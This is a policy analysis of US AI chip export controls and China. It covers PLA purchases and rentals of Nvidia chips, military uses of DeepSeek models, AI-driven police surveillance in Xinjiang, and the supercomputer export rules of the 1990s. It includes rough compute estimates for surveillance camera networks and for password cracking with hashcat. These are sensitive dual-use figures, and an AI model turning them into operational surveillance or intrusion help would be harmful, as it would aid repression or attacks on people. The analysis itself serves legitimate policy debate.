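Most of the evidence comes from documents that the PLA publishes to find suppliers. A tender, or invitation to bid, shows what a unit wanted. An award notice shows that the unit chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered. Patents and papers show that researchers worked on an idea. None of these documents can show that a system works or that the PLA has put it into service.

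### Chips the PLA buys or rents

The longest series of studies comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. It began in 2021 with *Harnessed Lightning*, which analyzed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The next year, *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. Nearly all the chips were American designs, and CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese ones.

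Ninety-seven chips would fill about a dozen servers. More importantly, probably none of them had needed an export license. None of the seven suppliers was on a US blacklist, and CSET compared chasing such middlemen to "whack-a-mole." It recommended controls based on a chip's technical characteristics instead of its buyer, and BIS took that approach in October 2022.

The PLA kept asking for the chips after the export controls began. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific chip. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records may predate the controls, but the H100 was barely on sale when they began, so nearly all the requests for it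 must have come later. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes these records as requests, so "acquiring" is a strong word for this evidence.

In the largest contract WireScreen found, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 computers for about $55 million. That is about $116,000 per computer, less than eight H100s alone would normally cost, so many of the computers probably had fewer or cheaper chips. Most known orders are far smaller. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Some of these buyers had hidden ties to military and intelligence bodies.

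Military units also rent computing power. The chips stay with the supplier, so customs officers have nothing to intercept. In July 2024 one unit asked for 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. If the request refers to ordinary processor cores, it equals about 1,140 cores running for a year, or perhaps 10 to 20 servers. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a larger deal, worth $2.8 million, with a commercial computing company. If an hour on one chip costs $2, that would pay for about 160 chips running all year.

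Even a small order can be useful, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to help it model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The larger model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model and sixteen can hold eight copies.

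### Models the PLA takes from civilian companies

The PLA can use these models without training them itself, because DeepSeek publishes the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines. A military unit can therefore benefit from the thousands of American chips used in training without owning or renting them.

Other armed forces do much the same. The US military has given millions of its personnel access to commercial models from Google, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists three military uses for language models: writing code for cyber operations, answering decision-makers' questions, and tailoring propaganda. The PLA has a particular reason to want help with propaganda. Its researchers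 have complained that it lacks staff who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincingly.

Reporters and researchers have found tenders for most of these uses. Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of military purchasing, since the PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day. Actual use could still be widespread, because a unit doesn't need to publish a tender to download a free model.

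The best-known political document on this subject is a letter Moolenaar sent to the Commerce Secretary on January 28, 2026, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). The committee had obtained Nvidia's records of its dealings with DeepSeek. According to the letter, Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently through what the company called "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware." In an internal report, Nvidia noted proudly that fully training DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. That equals about 1,900 chips running nonstop for two months, not counting earlier experiments.

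The Reuters report *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026) notes that the records date from 2024. Moolenaar conceded that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist then and that no public information identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia could also sell the H800 legally in China until October 2023. So the letter doesn't show that Nvidia knowingly helped the PLA. The letter's new evidence is about Nvidia's help to DeepSeek. Moolenaar relied on published research, mainly Cheung and Lau's, for evidence of the PLA's use of the models.

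Supporters and opponents of controls can both cite the letter. It shows that an American company's engineers, as well as its chips, contributed to a model that the PLA later wanted. But it also shows that a Chinese company could train a very good model with relatively little computing power, on deliberately weakened chips.

### What each military task needs

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, give the most detailed account of what the PLA wants from AI. They used a language model to help sort and translate more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, then read many of them closely. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They withheld citations to individual documents, which are no longer online,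 so outsiders can't easily check their readings.

None of these requests depends on AGI. A *Foreign Affairs* article on the same research described the PLA as "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" but betting on incremental gains, according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*.

The procurement studies don't measure how much computing power each task takes, so the estimates below are inferences from how the methods work and from the size of known orders.

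| Task | Example of what the PLA or affiliated researchers have sought | Likely need for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Translating foreign documents and video | A few for text; many to process large volumes of video and sensor data |
| Targeting | Detecting objects in satellite images | A few |
| Command support | A DeepSeek system that answers questions and analyzes flight paths | A few to run; thousands to train the original model |
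| Drones | Recognizing and tracking targets in flight | A few to train; small uncontrolled processors to run |
| Logistics | Little specific evidence | Probably few |
| Wargaming | Assessing thousands of battlefield scenarios | A few or many, depending on the method |
| Cyber operations | Cracking passwords; automated attacks | A few for passwords; possibly many for automated attacks |

**Intelligence analysis.** The PLA has asked for software to translate Ukrainian texts, transcribe foreign broadcasts and summarize think-tank reports. Processing text takes little computing power. A server that produces 2,000 words a second across all its jobs can translate about 170 million words a day, far more than any staff of linguists could. Video, satellite images and sonar recordings contain much more data. Probasco and colleagues found requests for extra storage and computing power just to establish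 what the ocean normally looks and sounds like, so that unusual objects would stand out.

**Targeting.** US doctrine divides targeting into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage, and most of the PLA's requests concerned the first three: finding, locating and tracking. A model that picks out ships in images may have only a few million weights, so a single server can train it. The Jerusalem Post reported that the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university filed a patent in June 2025 for a target detector it said it had trained on A100s. The benefit could be large even though the computing need is small. Many requests concerned submarines, where the United States has a big advantage. A navy that could reliably find American submarines would be much more dangerous in a war over Taiwan.

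**Command support.** In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, draft documents and analyze flight paths. The PLA hopes that such tools will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The quality of the original model matters a lot for these tools, and it depends partly on how much computing power the company had to train it. According to Cheung and Lau, some PLA experts warn that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gives unstable advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments.

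**Drones.** Data center chips use too much power for a drone. An H200 uses up to about 700 watts, while Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer module for robots, uses at most 60. The module's specifications imply a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100, below every threshold in export control category 3A090, and Chinese companies make comparable parts. Cheung and Lau quote a Chinese paper's claim that DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones. This could be true of smaller models derived from DeepSeek, but not of the full model, whose weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. Controls might matter more for swarms. The PLA requested a system that uses DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles, presumably from a computer on the ground.

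There is little evidence that the Chinese military uses AI chips for logistics. The Pentagon's annual report says better chips would support "hyper-proficient logistics networks" but gives no example. The Joint Logistics Support Force's rental contract is also weak evidence, because a contract for chip-hours doesn't show what the chips are used for. Armies have planned routes and stocks on ordinary computers for decades.

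**Wargaming.** Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. At more than 200 scenarios a second, the language model could hardly have reasoned at length about each one, so a conventional simulation probably assessed most of them. Deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error over huge numbers of simulated battles, needs much more computing power. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system that supports this method, and a unit training software this way could use thousands of chips.

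**Cyber operations.** WireScreen found that in January 2024 a PLA cyber unit asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying guesses until one works. A random eight-character password drawn from 95 keyboard characters has 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, possibilities. If each chip tries 100 billion a second, which is realistic only for a poorly protected password, eight chips can try them all in just over two hours. Each extra character multiplies the time by 95, so nine characters take about nine days and ten take more than two years. A hundred times as many chips would therefore let the unit crack passwords only one character longer in the same time. Gaming cards also crack passwords well, and most are exempt from the controls.

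Of all the tasks in the table, automated cyberattacks probably have the most to gain from both better models and more chips. A stronger model would find flaws that a weaker one misses, and a unit with more chips could run more copies of a model at once, each probing a different target. In March 2025 a cyber unit in Anhui Province asked for a training system that would use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s together with security equipment from Cisco and other American companies. WireScreen interprets this combination as a range for practicing attacks.

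### Why hawks distrust civilian buyers

Military-civil fusion gives the PLA organized access to work done in civilian companies and universities. According to the Department of Defense, Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of the commission that runs it. In AI, it works through conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks, which let military researchers learn what companies have developed and pay them to adapt it.

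Contract records show that many of the PLA's AI suppliers are not obviously military organizations. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The winners included 1,560 organizations, of which 338 won at least twice. CSET found that nearly three-quarters of those repeat winners reported no state ownership, and that most of these firms were founded after 2010. State-owned defense companies still play the leading role, but some universities without well-documented links to the defense sector also won contracts.

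Hawks conclude that no Chinese buyer can be treated as purely civilian. This claim is much stronger if it means that an American exporter can't tell which Chinese companies work for the PLA, or will later, than if it means that all of them do. A company can win its first military contract a year after buying the chips, rent them to a customer who conceals its identity, or receive an order from the security services, with which Chinese law requires it to cooperate. Nvidia also sells through partners in China, some of which have supplied organizations linked to the military, according to CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026). The claim that all Chinese companies work for the PLA is plainly false, since even 1,560 organizations are very few in a country where WireScreen tracks more than 20 million business entities.

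Moolenaar presented DeepSeek as proof of this. He argued that if the world's most valuable company couldn't foresee that a customer's technology would end up with the PLA, exporters' promises under the H200 rule offer little assurance. He asked Commerce to write guidance that would keep the PLA from getting the kind of access it had gained from DeepSeek, and accepted that strict enforcement might end H200 exports to China.

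The DeepSeek case supports a broader conclusion than Moolenaar drew from it. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but once DeepSeek had published its model's weights, the PLA could use the model without the company's cooperation. It could download an American company's open model in the same way. A rule about who may use the chips can't stop the PLA from using a published model. The only way to stop a Chinese company from training a model that the PLA might adopt is to keep the company from getting enough chips, whether or not it has military ties.

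This reasoning applies best to companies that build general-purpose models. A retailer that uses H200s to recommend shoes produces little that the PLA would want, though it could still rent out or resell the chips. Military-civil fusion is a good reason to distrust promises about who will use the chips, but it doesn't show how much the PLA gains from an average sale.

### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

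Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that "we don't have to worry" about the Chinese military using American chips, mainly because the PLA "simply can't rely" on them given the security risk. The United States could cut off supplies and updates at any time, and Chinese officers might fear that the chips contain hidden weaknesses. The Chip Security Act would add to their concerns by requiring many exported chips to have some check against diversion. Huang also says that China doesn't need American technology to build its military.

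To back this up, an Nvidia spokesperson said after Moolenaar's letter that Chinese-made chips could cover every military use in the country "with millions to spare," according to SpaceDaily. There is evidence of a shift toward Chinese chips. Many of the PLA requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips, has won defense contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi. Cheung and Lau take this as a sign that military demand for Chinese AI hardware is already substantial. By contrast, CSET had found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records.

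The PLA has repeatedly asked for American chips by name, which is the most direct evidence against Huang's claim that it would never rely on them. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. Some units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which let them meet a preference for domestic products on paper. Reuters also found 35 patent applications over two years from the National University of Defense Technology and seven other military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The A100s may have been exported before the controls, however, since the applications don't show when the hardware left the United States.

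Huang's argument also applies much better to weapons than to research. A missile has to work on the day of a war, so its designers have good reason to avoid a foreign part that might fail or become unavailable. A model, however, can run without the chips that trained it. A laboratory can train a target detector on A100s and install it on Huawei hardware, and the United States then has no way to disable it. Lack of support from Nvidia would inconvenience the laboratory, but the company's basic software is free to download.

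The claim that China has enough chips of its own is probably right for drones and most small models, and a few hundred Huawei chips could run DeepSeek for a large headquarters. The claim is less convincing for training the best general models. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China doesn't make enough high-quality chips for its AI ambitions. The Pentagon also judged that China was behind in the most advanced AI chips through 2024. A senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree." WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages at suppliers, which suggests that Chinese chips are not always an adequate substitute.

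### How much small orders can prove

Skeptics also object that the known purchases are too small to worry about. Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products doesn't enable anything new." Apart from the 474-computer cluster, most of the purchases were indeed small: 97 chips in 2020, 16 H100s for a laboratory, and 56 chips for a group of universities. Commercial AI companies buy chips by the thousands. Skeptics could add that every military experiments with AI and that most experiments fail.

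McFaul and Bresnick say their records don't show how widely the PLA uses American chips or how far it has adopted AI. The public totals are a minimum, because the PLA doesn't publish classified orders, and its most important work is likely to be classified. But hawks can't assume that the classified orders include a large number of American chips, because the PLA may be strictest about using Chinese chips in secret programs.

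Small orders can still be useful, as the targeting examples suggest. This supports the claim that chips matter to the PLA but weakens the case for controls, because two servers are easy to smuggle and a military laboratory will usually find the money. Sam Bresnick, who argues for restrictions, acknowledged to *The Wall Street Journal* that the wide range of technologies the PLA buys "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization," according to CSET.

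Controls are more effective against the companies whose models the PLA adopts, because those companies need thousands of chips, which are much harder to obtain secretly than sixteen. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) reports that the controls have constrained Chinese AI development. McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing China's leading AI companies will also slow the PLA.

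That inference is plausible, but it could fail for two reasons. First, the PLA was still working out its doctrine for AI warfare in 2024 and experimenting with different systems, according to the Department of Defense. If slow adoption is holding it back, a better model would add little until its officers learn to use the ones they have. Second, some Chinese companies, including Zhipu, reportedly already train models on Huawei's chips. If those models become good enough for military work, the PLA will have less need of models trained on Nvidia's.

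## How AI chips serve state surveillance in China

The public record shows far more about how the Chinese police use AI than about how the PLA does. Former officers have described the systems, whistleblowers have leaked software and blueprints, and police have detained thousands of people whom the software flagged. It is much less clear what export controls on new chips can do about this, because police built most of these systems before October 2022 and much of the equipment falls outside the controls.

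### From camera to arrest

The best-documented system is in Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities sent around a million people, mostly Uyghurs, to camps and prisons. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, reconstructed it for the Associated Press from leaked files and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers. With some general detail added on how recognition models work, the steps were these:

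1. Cameras filmed public places. Police collected records from banks, railways and phone companies, and officers went door to door for fingerprints and face scans.
2. Models turned some of this material into searchable records. A face recognition model converts a face into a list of a few hundred numbers, then looks for the closest match in a database. Other models read license plates or pick out words in speech and text.
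3. A central database joined the records into a file on each person. Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad."
4. Administrators questioned people and gave them risk scores, often on a 100-point scale, with deductions for growing a beard or simply for being Uyghur.
5. The software gave officials lists of names, and police interrogated or detained the people on them. In one week in 2017 IJOP flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious," and police detained most of them.

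AI chips matter mainly in the second step. Joining records and adding up scores is ordinary database work, and in Xinjiang it ran largely on software from companies such as Oracle and Microsoft. The technology was also crude. Cameras often misidentified people, and engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly marked as high-risk. Officers were still told that "computers cannot lie." The system could do enormous harm without accurate models because nearly 100,000 newly recruited officers were there to act on whatever it produced.

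### How many chips a city needs

A few servers can train a face or vehicle recognition model in days or weeks, and the developer can then copy it to every city in the country. Running the model takes more computing power in total because it has to process video from every camera, all day.

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, gives a sense of scale. Its "City Brain," which combines data for both city services and the police, was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, according to Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Nobody has published the number of chips behind it, so the estimate below rests on three assumptions:

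- The system checks five images a second from each camera.
- Each image takes 100 billion operations, which is typical of a mid-sized model that finds people and vehicles.
- An H200 achieves a quarter of its listed speed, or about 495 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

The cameras then need 290,000 × 5 × 100 billion operations per second, or 145,000 trillion, which about 290 H200s can perform. About 15 more chips could match the faces, even if every camera showed a new face each second and the system compared it with 25 million stored faces. Decompressing the video might multiply the total several times over, although cheaper processors can handle that.

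The district could use gaming cards instead of H200s. Nvidia's RTX 4060, which has a list price of $299, performs about 121 trillion 8-bit operations per second. On the same assumptions, 4,800 of these cards could check all the cameras for about $1.4 million. The card's TPP is around 970, far below the thresholds for export controls.

Covering the whole country would take about 600,000 H200s if the national network has 600 million cameras, an estimate that Ryan and colleagues cite. A limit on China's total supply of AI chips could therefore matter if the police wanted to analyze every feed centrally. They have less reason to do so when a camera or door terminal can recognize faces by itself.

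Newer models need far more computing power. Suppose Pudong wanted a model that could answer questions about a scene, such as whether a crowd was starting to protest. A model with 7 billion weights might need 14 trillion operations per image. Checking one image a second from each camera would take about 8,200 H200s, while one image a minute would take about 140. Police who want this kind of surveillance across many cities have a reason to want export-controlled chips.

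### American chips in Chinese surveillance

The best-known case is the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang's capital. The Chinese company Sugon, which has close ties to the PLA, built the center. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that it had run on Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016, and that its computers could process more footage in a day than a person could watch in a year (copy of the article posted by Low, 2020). The leaders of a US government commission on China wrote to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the center (CECC, *Chairs Ask CEOs of Intel and NVIDIA*).

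Police also asked for American chips by name. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* reports that at least eight police projects required both Intel and NVIDIA chips for software meant to detect Uyghurs. Intel condemned this use and said it hadn't known about it.

According to Kang, the flow of American technology to China slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions over Xinjiang, and Chinese companies have since built on that technology and partly replaced it. But procurement records showed that Nvidia and Intel chips were still critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025. Nvidia told the Associated Press that it doesn't work with the police in China or make surveillance systems. In 2022 it posted that two Chinese surveillance firms were using its chips for patrol drones and to identify people by their walk. It says those relationships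 have ended.

Evidence that the most powerful chips serve surveillance is weaker. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that in July 2025 Bloomberg found plans to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s in western China, with around 70% of the computing power in a single compound backed by the Xinjiang government. These were only investment plans, and Bloomberg's sources knew of no smuggling network able to obtain 100,000 such chips, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Land and power are cheap in Xinjiang, so a data center there may also serve commercial customers elsewhere.

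*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), the most detailed recent study, points to much more modest hardware. Kondi searched about 420,000 government-approved projects in Xinjiang for references to data centers. One result was a $113,000 contract from October 2024 for a vocational school in Yanqi County, run by a paramilitary organization under US sanctions. The contract called for 15 face recognition terminals from the Chinese company Hikvision, each able to store 50,000 faces and identify one in under 0.2 seconds. The terminals control entry to the cafeteria and other buildings, and send an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. Ten desktop computers with Nvidia gaming cards do further processing. None of the chips in the contract needed an export license.

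A more recent case may involve restricted hardware. Minzu University in Beijing, which specializes in ethnic minorities, bought a face recognition server for a "smart classroom," according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). C4ADS's entry on the purchase doesn't name the chip.

### Language models for censors and police

Much of what the authorities want to know is in text and speech rather than images. Automated systems can sort everyone's messages, as the National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* points out, and not just the few that officers could read by hand, although officials still make most of the decisions.

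Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built systems that scan posts, images and video. They sell these systems to smaller companies, which the law requires to police their own users. Human reviewers still handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. In 100 job advertisements for reviewers from 2025, the most common pay was about $420 to $840 a month.

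Police and prosecutors are adopting language models too. In February 2025 Hangzhou said it had added DeepSeek's R1 model to its City Brain, and a county police bureau in Gansu said its DeepSeek system could analyze suspects' movements. Shanghai prosecutors who want to depart from a model's recommendation, for example by not bringing charges, must explain why and get approval. Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of these capabilities may be little more than marketing.

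Monitoring minority languages may be the clearest new surveillance capability. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because the market is small, so the state is paying for better ones. Since 2023, a national laboratory at Minzu University has been developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform." It also collects material from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, where some speakers of these languages live.

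Text monitoring doesn't necessarily take many chips. If a model with 7 billion weights read 10 billion messages a day, each about 100 word fragments long, it would need around 330 H200s on the same assumption about speed. A simple keyword filter could reduce that number by sending the model only suspicious messages.

### Human rights in export law

American law allows export controls for human rights reasons as well as military ones. The Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy includes "the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy" among the purposes of controls. Until 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered human rights only when it reviewed licenses for "crime control" items, according to Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls*. BIS's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons*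 (2020) extended human rights review to all other items except those controlled because they are in short supply. Reviewers can now consider whether a product might enable censorship, surveillance or detention.

Surveillance was also one of the stated reasons for the first chip controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using AI tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights." The controls' formal basis was "regional stability," but BIS also cited human rights when it set the presumption of denial. The performance thresholds are unrelated to surveillance, though, since a camera network can run on weak chips.

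The Entity List is a more direct tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security added eleven organizations to it in March 2023 because of human rights abuses, according to the bureau's *Human Rights*. The 2026 rule on H200 sales bars military end users, which US export regulations define to include national police. That restriction is harder to apply to a cloud company that rents chips to a police bureau.

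Congress banned exports of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban doesn't account for newer technology or for general-purpose products that police can use.

### Would fewer chips mean less surveillance?

The evidence on camera networks is against one human rights argument for the controls, that Chinese police with fewer American chips will be able to monitor fewer people, or monitor them less closely. China launched its national camera program in 2011, and face recognition was in wide use by the early 2020s. In late 2022, soon after the controls began, police tracked down people who had protested against Covid lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces.

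Chinese police also have substitutes for the chips the controls do cover. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model to servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. That month, Reuters' *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips* (2025) described a $390 million data center in Qinghai that uses only Chinese AI chips. Censors can also use low-paid human reviewers instead of chips. If chips became scarce, the government could give the police priority, and commercial users would probably feel the shortage first.

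The best argument on the other side is that early controls might slow surveillance before China can supply its own technology. A researcher told Kang that China's own capability had been "close to zero" when American companies began selling to its police. Millward and Peterson (2020) wrote that China still had no good alternative to Western chips and storage for surveillance. Strict controls in 2010 might have slowed the camera networks considerably. Police use of large language models is at a similarly early stage, so denying chips now could delay the next generation of surveillance. But the police, like the PLA, can already download DeepSeek's models and run them on a few chips. The controls could still slow improvements in the models and keep large-scale video analysis expensive, though the benefit would probably be modest.

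### Refusing complicity

The other version of the argument is that Americans shouldn't supply the tools of repression, even if the police could buy the same tools elsewhere and surveillance didn't fall. People commonly reason this way about other goods and services. A locksmith, for example, can refuse to help a burglar without first proving that every other locksmith would refuse.

This version of the argument concerns abuses that have already happened, so it doesn't depend on any view about AGI. It requires a connection between the sale and the abuse, and some reason to think the seller knew or should have known, but not proof that refusing the sale would protect anyone. Kang found many cases that meet both requirements. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition," and in 2022 Seagate advertised hard drives that would help Chinese police "control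 key persons."

After the Associated Press published these findings, lawmakers called on American companies to stop selling surveillance equipment to Chinese police, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said Congress would probably have to subpoena them, according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025). Their demand concerned sales to the police, whereas the chip bills are mostly about how powerful a chip is and which country it goes to. The two versions of the argument can give different answers about the same sale:

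| Sale | Would refusing it reduce surveillance? | Would refusing it avoid complicity? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards for the Yanqi school | Hardly, because substitutes are cheap | Yes |
| H200s for a police data center in Xinjiang | Possibly, if the police want large new models | Yes |
| H200s for a company that sells censorship software | Slightly | Yes, if the seller knows or should know |
| H200s for a hospital in Shanghai | No, unless someone diverts them | No, unless diversion is likely |

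The aim of refusing complicity therefore supports controls that cover more products but fewer buyers than the present ones. Such controls would stop the sale of a $299 gaming card, a hard drive or a database to a police bureau, but there would be little reason to stop sales to the hospital. C4ADS (2026) recommends measures of this kind: putting China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries on the Entity List, and requiring checks after shipment on dual-use technology bound for regions with records of atrocities. Existing US sanctions on China Telecom mainly stop Americans from trading its shares and bar it from federal contracts, and its Xinjiang branch still works for the organization that runs the Yanqi school.

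The objection to equipping abusive police also applies outside China. Kang notes that American authorities use AI to track and detain migrants, and that China sells surveillance technology to Iran and Russia. A rule that applies only to China needs a further reason, such as the scale of the abuses in Xinjiang or the rivalry between the United States and China.

Supporters of a countrywide limit can reply that buyers are hard to separate. China Telecom sells phone service to ordinary households and also serves military and intelligence customers, and military-civil fusion creates the same difficulty for defense sales. If any large buyer might pass its chips to the police, an exporter can be certain of avoiding complicity only if it sells to nobody in China. But most people don't think a remote chance of misuse makes a seller complicit. To justify refusing to sell to a hospital on these grounds,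 supporters would have to show that chips sold to ordinary Chinese buyers often end up with the police. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

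## Supercomputers, weapons simulation and the export rules of the 1990s

Long before the current chip controls, the United States kept fast computers from its rivals because such computers help to design weapons. BIS gave the same reason for the 2022 controls, though the sponsors of the current bills seldom mention it. The older rules worked similarly, by limiting the speed of computers that could be exported, and the limit became obsolete within a few years.

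### Bombs, codes and aircraft

A weapons simulation divides a device into small cells, calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each one, then repeats the calculation for the next small step in time. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional model produces eight times as many of them, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. Aircraft designers use similar methods to calculate how air flows over a wing. Codebreakers need fast computers to try huge numbers of possible keys.

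The United States and its allies began coordinating export controls against the communist countries in 1949. In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers, to control sales jointly. When the two governments revised the agreement in 1991, the White House cited nuclear weapons and missiles as reasons for the controls, and President George H. W. Bush later added codebreaking, missile defense and antisubmarine warfare.

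The nuclear reason for controlling computer exports became more important when testing stopped. The United States carried out its 1,054th and last nuclear test on September 23, 1992, and the need to maintain its weapons without further tests drove a huge expansion in computing, according to C4ISRNET's *How US nuclear testing moratorium launched a supercomputing revolution* (2022). China stopped testing in 1996, after only 45 tests. The US Energy Department concluded that if China kept to the test ban, it would need fast computers for its weapons more than any other country would.

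But a computer can't fully replace test results. American designers still calibrate their codes with data from underground tests, and the codes can't reliably predict results outside the range of those data, according to the National Academies. China has fewer tests to draw on, which gives it more reason to want a powerful computer but also makes the computer's results harder to trust.

### Thresholds, notices and inspections

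The export rules of the 1990s measured a computer's performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, this was a single number calculated from the hardware and adjusted for the length of the numbers it processed. From 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers, with China in the third alongside Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a license to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in those countries, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers.

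Exporters had to decide for themselves which kind of buyer they were dealing with, and this soon went wrong. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the license requirement, and a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Congress tightened the rules in the defense act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. It had three main requirements:

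- **Notice before a sale.** An exporter had to notify Commerce before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within 10 days, the exporter needed a license.
- **Notice to Congress.** The president could raise the threshold for these notices only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.
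- **Inspection after shipment.** Commerce had to check every such computer after it arrived.

Congress therefore received notice of changes in the threshold, but not of each sale, as it would under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

The inspections fell behind immediately. Third-tier countries received 390 of these computers in the first year, according to BIS's *Commerce Report* (1999). Commerce checked 104 of them and reported no problems. The other 286, nearly two-thirds of them in China, had not been checked, according to *Export Controls*, a September 1999 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). One unfinished check had already indicated that two computers might have gone to a military user. China had agreed to inspections only in June 1998, and it insisted that its own officials conduct them within six months of a computer's arrival. Inspectors could confirm where a computer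 was but could not tell what it had been used to calculate.

By then a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, had investigated the trade. The House created the committee in June 1998, after allegations that two American satellite companies had passed rocket technology to China. The committee approved its report unanimously and made 38 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. A declassified version of the report appeared in May 1999. The Cox committee has no formal connection with today's Select Committee.

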